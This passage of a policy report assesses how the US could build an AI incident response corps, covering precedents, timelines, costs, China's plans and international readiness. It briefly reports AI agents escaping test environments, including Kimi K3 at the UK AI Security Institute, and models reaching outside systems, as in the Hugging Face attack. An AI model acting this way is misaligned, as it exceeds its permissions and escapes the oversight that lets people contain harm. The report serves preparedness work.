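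The Energy Department looks like the strongest candidate, with its national laboratories, powerful computers and long-standing ties to universities and industry. The proposal's main reservation is that emergency response is not the department's primary mission, although it has kept nuclear scientists on call for about half a century. NIST's specialists could help the department choose AI reservists, since the laboratories may not know which skills matter most in a frontier model incident.

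The proposal is to model the legal authority for the corps on the Surge Capacity Force. That would help with the rules for activation, but the force's volunteers already work for the federal government, so a law for an AI corps would also have to deal with private salaries, company shares and people who have never worked in an agency.

### Earlier reserves that came to little

The United States has tried similar reserves before. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can create a reserve of executives for national emergencies. Its members, largely from industry, were supposed to stay in their normal jobs until the government activated them, but it never did. A 1983 audit found low membership, inconsistent recruitment and training, very little money and vague job assignments. The reserve has been defunct since the end of the Cold War. Congress never funded another reserve, part of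 the Civilian Response Corps.

More recently, Congress considered a reserve to respond to cyberattacks. Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a pilot project for the Defense and Homeland Security departments in the *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act* (2021). Members would have needed previous federal or military experience, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Senators Rosen, Blackburn and Reps. Panetta, Calvert Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation*. That requirement would make vetting easier, but it would exclude most of the researchers an AI reserve was meant to recruit.

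Senators approved the bill unanimously in committee, according to Defense Daily's *Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Bill Approved By Senate Panel*. The committee sent an amended version, the *Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2022), to the full Senate in April 2022. Eleven months later the sponsors had to start again with two bills, one for each department, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Rosen Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Strengthen Federal Response to Cyberattacks* (2023).

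A version in the Congressional Record (2023) that July would have let an agency director appoint up to 30 reservists to temporary jobs without competition after a significant incident, and would have required the director to notify Congress each time. O'Brien and colleagues do not mention a working civilian cyber reserve in their 2025 survey of hiring routes, so any pilot that followed was probably small or inactive. Even so, starting an AI reserve with a limit of 30 might be sensible, because Congress could see whether it worked before paying for a larger one.

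The idea also has support on the right. Mahmood, whose think tank is close to President Trump, wants Congress to create a part-time reserve for the US Tech Force. His proposal and the White House's order for a strategic reserve suggest that an AI corps could win support from both parties, as the cyber bills did.

The earlier plans failed despite political support, though. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* raises a fair question. The president can order agencies to recruit people through existing routes, but he would need Congress to raise pay limits and probably to provide job protection.

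### Objections to the corps

The objection that AI skills soon go out of date is the easiest to answer, because reservists would keep learning in their normal jobs and the programme office could replace members whose skills were no longer useful. This gives reservists an advantage over permanent employees who no longer work on frontier models. The advantage is smaller for members from universities and non-profits, who may have limited access to the newest systems.

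Citizenship is a harder problem. In 2022, 59% of the AI doctorates awarded by American universities went to people who were not US citizens. Non-citizens generally cannot get security clearances, and the proposal leaves this question to future research. Its footnotes mention two possible solutions. One version of Schedule A allows agencies to hire foreigners when they cannot find qualified citizens, and the government can sometimes give non-citizens limited access to classified information. Starting with unclassified work would be simpler.

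Employers may also need their experts most during a crisis. When one company's agents escape, its competitors will want to check their own systems. According to the proposal, companies might still release people in return for public recognition, modest financial support, tax incentives or better relations with the government, and most assignments would last only days or weeks. These incentives may work for a small incident, but a company is unlikely to lend its best investigators when its own products might be at risk.

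Job protection would do little to change this. A company could not dismiss a reservist for answering a call-up, but her manager could still ask her to stay, and she might still feel that her colleagues needed her more.

Conflicts of interest are the most serious objection. Special government employees may keep their outside salaries, but it is a crime for them to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers or restrict what a reservist sees. The rules can also affect people after they leave government. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have told its staff that anyone substantially involved in a government matter cannot work on the same matter when they return.

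According to the proposal, the risk is smaller in an emergency because assignments are short and the work is mostly technical, with few decisions about policy. This is fairly convincing for someone who helps a hospital remove a stray agent from its servers, but much less so for someone diagnosing an incident. For example, whether OpenAI's staff should have understood a warning in June is partly a technical question, and the answer could affect the company's value and legal position.

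Conflicts of interest could also exclude more people than the proposal allows for. Suppose a reserve has 100 members, with 20 at each of three AI companies and 40 at universities, non-profits and research centres. An incident at one company rules out its 20 employees. The company would probably also object to 40 people from its two competitors examining its models and internal messages. This would leave only the 40 members from outside the three companies to investigate the developer, although people from the other two companies could still help the victims.

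A reserve should therefore recruit many of its investigators from outside the AI companies, even if company researchers know the newest models better. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE would be good sources of recruits, because many of their staff already have security clearances and experience working with the government.

The corps would also need legal powers that the proposal does not provide. In the proposal's scenario about leaked military secrets, the Defense Department gets legal orders to cut off access to the model, and the company then helps the experts examine its records. If a developer refused to cooperate, even a reservist who arrived on the first day might have to wait for a court order to see its logs.

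## How quickly an AI response capacity could be built

If the US government decided on 1 January 2027 to build an AI response capacity, it could probably have 15 borrowed employees ready between March and July. The first newly hired specialists would take ten months to almost three years, and the first reserve members 18 months to more than five years. The shortest estimates assume steady White House support.

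### The cases side by side

For bodies that do not deploy, the build time in the table runs until their first useful work. A dash means the figure is unknown or does not apply.

| Case | Decision | First money | First deployment or work | Planned and actual strength | Build time | Activation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Response Corps | July 2004 | June 2008 | Second half of 2006, by a pilot group | 4,250 planned; 721 in January 2012 | About 2 years | 48 hours promised for active members |
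| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 1950 or 1951 | — | July 1951, first class | 23 in the first class | About a year | Same day for officers already posted nearby |
| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | 1974 or 1975 | — | January 1978 at the latest | About 120 sent to Canada | Under 4 years | Same day, after seven weeks of preparation |
| Surge Capacity Force | 2006 | — | Late 2012 | 1,194 in the first deployment | About 6 years | 48 hours planned |
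| HealthCare.gov rescue | 11 October 2013 | — | 18 October 2013 | 7 in the first group | 7 days | 7 days |
| National Guard Civil Support Teams | May 1998 | — | 11 September 2001 | 10 teams planned; 9 certified by then | 40 months | 90 minutes for an advance party |
| Cyber Mission Force | 2012 | Fiscal year 2014 | October 2016, minimum standard | Nearly 6,200 planned; about 5,000 in 2016 | About 4 years | — |
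| DHS cyber hiring system | 2014 | — | By May 2022, first hire | 150 planned in the first year; 189 in post after 31 months | Over 7 years | — |
| UK AI taskforce | April 2023 | April 2023 | By February 2024 | 50 to 60 researchers planned; over 30 in May 2024 | 10 months | Minutes, on its own machines |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | — | August 2026, first formal requests | Over 140 planned; about 145 in 2026 | 31 months | — |
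| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | December 2024 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 47 firms in June 2026 | 9 months | Up to 48 hours for an answer, then no fixed limit |
| US Tech Force | December 2025 | — | By May 2026 | 1,000 planned; about 500 in November 2026 | 5 months | — |

Five of the 12 started work within about a year, and most of those five used people or organisations that already existed. The HealthCare.gov engineers had jobs they could leave for a few weeks, ENISA had bought cyber services before, and the British taskforce was part of a government department. The slow ones often had to finish a new system first. DHS designed its own pay and entrance tests, and FEMA spent more than three years on an operating plan for its volunteers.

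Early funding also helped. Britain announced £100 million along with its taskforce, whereas the Civilian Response Corps waited four years for its own budget. Senior backing probably mattered at least as much, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis or summit that produced it.

These efforts took different amounts of time partly because they were trying to build different things. Britain needed a couple of dozen researchers to begin testing, while the Cyber Mission Force had to train thousands of people. The AI Office spent much of its 31 months waiting for its legal powers to take effect.

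The table cannot show how many months any one advantage saves, because it covers only twelve cases and they are not a random sample. Each was chosen because it is well documented or resembles something a government might do about AI. Plans that officials dropped early leave little record, so the table may omit the slowest builds.

### What the estimates assume

All three schedules start with a formal decision on 1 January 2027. A group counts as ready when it has completed a joint exercise and can begin work remotely within a day of a call. The schedules assume that nobody resigns and that agencies find suitable candidates at the pay they can offer. They leave out the time needed to get legal access to a developer's records, because Congress could grant that access in a month or refuse it.

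Where the cases don't show how long a step took, the numbers are judgements. Readers who think a step would take longer can add the difference to every later date.

### Borrowing 15 government employees

The quickest way to build a response capacity is to borrow people from CAISI, CISA, the NSA's AI security centre and the Energy Department's laboratories. These people already have government jobs or contracts, and many have security clearances.

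| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The White House names a host agency and a leader | 15 January 2027 | 12 February 2027 |
| Agencies release 15 people | 29 January | 9 April |
| Everyone has accounts and equipment | 19 February | 21 May |
| The team completes a short course and a joint exercise | 19 March | 16 July |

Building the capacity would take an estimated 11 to 28 weeks. The HealthCare.gov group started in one week, but its members had done similar work before and had no training period. The borrowed AI team could also respond to an incident before finishing its training, though less well.

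The slowest step in the high estimate is getting managers to release staff. The leader should therefore ask for specific people by name rather than start by surveying every AI specialist in government. Such a survey could cause long delays, as DHS missed its deadline for listing its own cyber jobs by more than two years.

Borrowing staff would leave the lending organization short of people, a loss that no budget would show. CAISSI's predecessor had just over 20 staff in late 2025, so taking five would have removed almost a quarter of them. Few members of the borrowed team, if any, would have trained a frontier model. The team could triage incidents and preserve evidence, but it would need outside help with a difficult diagnosis.

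### Hiring a standing team of 40

A standing team needs money, recruits, clearances and training. The table gives separate dates for the first 12 people, who could handle one incident, and for the full team of 40.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Money becomes available | 1 March 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| The agency selects the first 12 | 1 July 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| The first 12 start work | 1 July 2027 | 1 April 2029 |
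| The first 12 are ready | 1 November 2027 | 1 October 2029 |
| All 40 are ready | 1 September 2028 | 1 December 2030 |

In the low estimate, an agency finds the money in its existing budget within two months and hires the first group in four. Recruits start with unclassified company records while investigators finish their clearances. Training takes four months, which allows about nine weeks of courses followed by several exercises. Nine weeks is the least coursework that a member of a Civil Support Team receives in two years. The other 28 people join at about three a month, the British taskforce's rate.

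By that estimate, a first group would be in place in ten months, which is how long the British taskforce took to start testing. Planning on anything faster would be unwise, since the taskforce needed that long even with the Prime Minister's support and an international summit to prepare for.

In the high estimate, the agency waits for the next fiscal year, takes six months to choose people, and lets nobody start before getting a clearance, which takes 12 months. Training takes six months, and the other 28 recruits arrive at a rate of two a month. The first group is ready after 33 months and the full team after 47.

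New money may arrive even later than 1 October 2027. For fiscal year 2025, Congress extended the previous year's budget instead of passing a new one, so the testing centre's funding stayed at $10 million.

### Adding a reserve of 200

The reserve depends on the standing team, since five of the 40 permanent staff would run it.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve has a legal basis | Already exists | 1 January 2029 |
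| The office and its rules are ready | 1 October 2027 | 1 July 2030 |
| The agency has hired and vetted the first 50 | 1 April 2028 | 1 January 2032 |
| The first 50 are ready | 1 July 2028 | 1 April 2032 |
| All 200 are ready | 1 January 2030 | 1 October 2033 |

In the low estimate, the agency uses existing hiring routes and restricts reservists to unclassified work, so work can begin as soon as the first permanent staff arrive in July 2027. These staff spend three months writing the rules. The agency then recruits 50 reservists every six months and trains each group for three months while they keep their ordinary jobs. Many of the early reservists would come from universities and non-profits, which can lend staff under existing law.

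The high estimate allows two years for Congress to pass a law on pay and job protection, 18 months to set up an office and write regulations, and 18 months to hire and fully clear the first group. The total of 63 months is plausible, since FEMA's Surge Capacity Force took about six years. The estimate also assumes that Congress will act, although Congress never funded the Civilian Response Corps's reserve.

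If the 200 had the same mix of employers as in the earlier example, only about 80 of them could investigate a developer without an obvious conflict of interest.

A government would do best to start all three on the same day. The borrowed employees could do the work for the first year, then help train the new staff and return to their agencies as the standing team grows.

### What the standing team would cost

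The best available figures come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. To estimate what the testing centre needed, they assumed a salary of $190,000, close to the normal federal maximum. They added 30% of salary for benefits and paid leave and 50% for overheads, bringing the annual cost per employee to $342,000.

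Forty people would cost $13.7 million a year, slightly more than the $12 million assumed earlier and over a third more than CAISI's budget of about $10 million.

Salaries are also only part of the cost. For a centre of 100 people, Egan and colleagues allowed another $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. At the same rate per person, a team of 40 would need another $10 million, for a total of almost $24 million. A response team would give out few grants, but it would need spare equipment and someone on duty at weekends, so its total cost would probably be between $14 million and $24 million.

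Higher pay would change this estimate more than anything else. A software engineer in the AI industry earns roughly $500,000. At that salary, with the same percentages added on top, the staff would cost $36 million. That figure is probably too high, since office rent does not rise with salaries.

The reserve would be cheap by comparison. Training 200 people for ten days a year, at the daily cost of a permanent employee, would cost about $3 million annually. Top Secret clearances for all of them would add a one-time cost of about $1 million.

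These sums are small next to the budgets think tanks already recommend for the testing centre, which CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts at $59 million to $100 million a year. But a bigger testing budget would not necessarily add responders. Egan and colleagues listed 100 posts for the centre, including experts in cyber security, biology and Chinese influence on models, and set none aside for incident response.

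### What emergency money or a new hiring law would change

Congress can pass laws very quickly in a crisis. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, took just over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature, according to Egan and colleagues. The CHIPS Act, which subsidised computer chip factories, took more than a year, and an ordinary federal regulation usually takes two or three years.

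A new law's effect on the standing team depends on which delay the law removes. The table starts from the high estimate and makes one change at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Change | First 12 ready | Time from decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 October 2029 | 33 months |
| Emergency money arrives on 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2029 | 26 months |
| A new law cuts hiring from six months to two | 1 November 2028 | 22 months |
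| Recruits may do unclassified work before their clearances arrive | 1 November 2027 | 10 months |

The last change saves a year, more than the other two combined, and an agency could probably make it without Congress. Some of the team would still have to wait for clearances before working on incidents involving secrets.

A hiring law could slow hiring down if the agency had to design a new personnel system first, as the Department of Homeland Security did. Congress could avoid this by copying an existing hiring authority, setting a deadline and telling the agency to skip the usual public comment period on its rules.

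Congress would most likely provide emergency money after a serious incident, too late for the new team to respond to it. The money might also last only a year or two, and a specialist with a good job elsewhere may not leave it for a post that could lose its funding in the next budget.

### AI would change during the build

Egan and colleagues compared the government's pace with that of AI progress. President Trump ordered an AI plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later. In that time, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, nearly tripled, doubling about every four months.

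If that rate held, the length of tasks AI systems can do would double six times during a two-year build, making it 64 times longer. If they could do tasks that take people an hour when the president approved the team, they could do tasks that take eight working days when the team was ready. The rate may not hold, and it was slower over a longer period. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take people about five minutes, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could do tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. That is a doubling about every six months. At that pace, task length would double four times in two years, making it 16 times longer.

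At the faster rate, the borrowed team would be ready after one or two doublings, and the first 12 recruits after two and a half to eight doublings.

The main consequence for responders is that detailed knowledge of particular models would not last. A course and exercises written in early 2027 would need rewriting before the second group took them. An agent that works alone for days also has more time to copy files or collect passwords than one that works for an hour, and it leaves a much longer record, which people could not read in full themselves. The team would therefore need its own AI tools and would have to replace them regularly, because the model it vetted in 2027 might be badly out of date by 2029.

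Responders may also have to deal with models that hardly anyone outside the company that developed them has used. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 the models AI companies used internally were about two months ahead of those they had released. One of the models behind the July attack was unreleased. This is a reason to recruit people who learn quickly, even if they know less about current models, and to give them regular practice with new ones.

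Investigations would not necessarily become 64 times harder or need 64 times as many people. The measure covers software tasks, and a model that can do a longer task is not necessarily more likely to escape or do harm. Responders would benefit from better AI too, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

Waiting for AI technology to stabilize before building a response team would be a mistake, because much of the work would hardly change as the technology does. Responders would still have to copy logs before a company deleted them, warn affected organizations such as hospitals, and decide whether a system was safe to restart. A team that started in 2027 could learn to do these things on simpler incidents.

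### China's approach: adding AI to existing emergency plans

A government could avoid much of this delay by adding AI to the emergency systems it already has. China did this at the national level in February 2025, when its new emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

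Chinese law already divided emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260, a national standards committee, used the same four phases in a guide for companies that offer generative AI. It released a draft in December 2024 and the final version nine months later. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

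More detailed rules for agents followed. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

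China had a written procedure for AI emergencies about a year before the United States published its ten voluntary practices. Using an existing framework probably helped, because the drafters didn't have to debate what the phases of an emergency should be.

China's procedures are much less developed for the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains weak. They want each developer to say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Their proposal, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, is mostly about prevention.

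It is also unclear which officials would take charge. The national plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as crime and terrorism, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*. Officials could treat an AI agent acting outside human control as an accident or, if they suspected an attack, as a crime. They could lose the first hours deciding which it was. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it could not tell at first what had attacked it.

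China has a further problem with containment because many of its developers publish models for anyone to download. The Standard reports that in August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the limits of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute could shut down its own copy, but the developer could not switch off a copy that someone else was running. A duty on developers to block bad behaviour would therefore do little good. If such a copy misbehaved, the authorities would have to find whoever was running it.

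### American proposals to use existing systems

Egan and colleagues also want to build on what exists by having CISA update its incident playbooks with help from AI companies, hold regular exercises with them, and bring them into a planned centre for sharing information about threats. CISA already held two AI exercises in June and September 2024, the first with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and officials from four allied countries. By January 2025 it had used the lessons to publish a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. This took only seven months from the first exercise, though the guide depends on voluntary cooperation.

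Existing systems can also be slow. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. It released a draft update in late 2024 but had not finished it by November 2025. If officials added a chapter on AI to a plan like this and did not update it, the chapter would be useless within a year or two.

CISA does have one fast legal power, which is to order civilian federal agencies to deal with a serious cyber threat. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a product with a dangerous flaw, and it could probably order them to disconnect a faulty AI product from their networks too. But these orders bind only civilian agencies and firms that run systems for them, so CISA could not use one to make OpenAI shut down an agent.

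Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board to investigate incidents after they happen, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. It would replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. One of those investigations took almost a year, so such a board would be too slow to help contain an incident. But it could have examined OpenAI's conduct in May and June, which the company excluded from the independent analysis it requested.

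In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, a gap that better playbooks alone would not fill. Without a threshold, a duty officer may wait for certainty or call out the whole team for a false alarm. The researchers recommend shared definitions, detection criteria and regular training for the people who must raise the alarm. They also warn that ordinary cyber defences, though essential, may not be enough to contain an AI system.

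The number of incidents may be the best argument for using existing bodies. Jackson, also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that damaging AI incidents could become a persistent part of life. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this some support. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported three more cases in which its models had reached outside systems, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed, according to War on the Rocks. An initial team of 12 specialists could not investigate four incidents at once, but an existing agency with 2,000 staff could at least take calls, warn victims and help restore their systems.

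A response team might achieve nothing in the most extreme incidents. Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. For irreversible losses, he recommends spending on resilience in advance to reduce what an AI system could attack. Power companies, hospitals and network operators would have to do most of that work.

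Adding AI incidents to existing response systems is a sensible first step, and it could begin in the same week as borrowing the 15 employees. It would cover notification, help to victims and much of the coordination, but it would not provide staff who can explain why an agent left its test environment, or give them the right to see the evidence.

### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, was the first broad comparison of countries' readiness. It covers 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions.

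About 40% of the 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents and learning from them. Six countries had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven had them for sharing information and holding exercises across borders. Far more countries, 16, had them for monitoring risks.

The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information, mainly laws and official websites. They grouped the answers under 22 headings and gave each country one of five grades for each. They counted the top two grades as relatively stable. They assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and exercises and other actions since January 2024. They did not give overall scores or rankings.

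To get the second-highest grade for incident response, a country must have an emergency plan that covers AI and one supporting arrangement, such as rules for coordination between agencies. It must also have held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident. The grade is a fair test of whether a government has started preparing but a weak one of how well it would respond, because a country could earn it without employing anyone who could diagnose a problem in a frontier model.

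The method can also be too harsh. A good general plan for cyberattacks gets no credit unless it mentions AI, even if the people behind it would handle most of an AI incident well. World Internet Conference acknowledges that an arrangement may exist even when no public evidence of it is found, and emergency plans are often secret. The cut-off date also excludes Britain's new unit for rogue agents and the American practices of October.

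The 24 countries are not a random sample. The researchers chose them partly because enough public information was available, and more than half are rich. About 40% of them have a basic arrangement for responding to AI incidents, and the worldwide share is probably lower.
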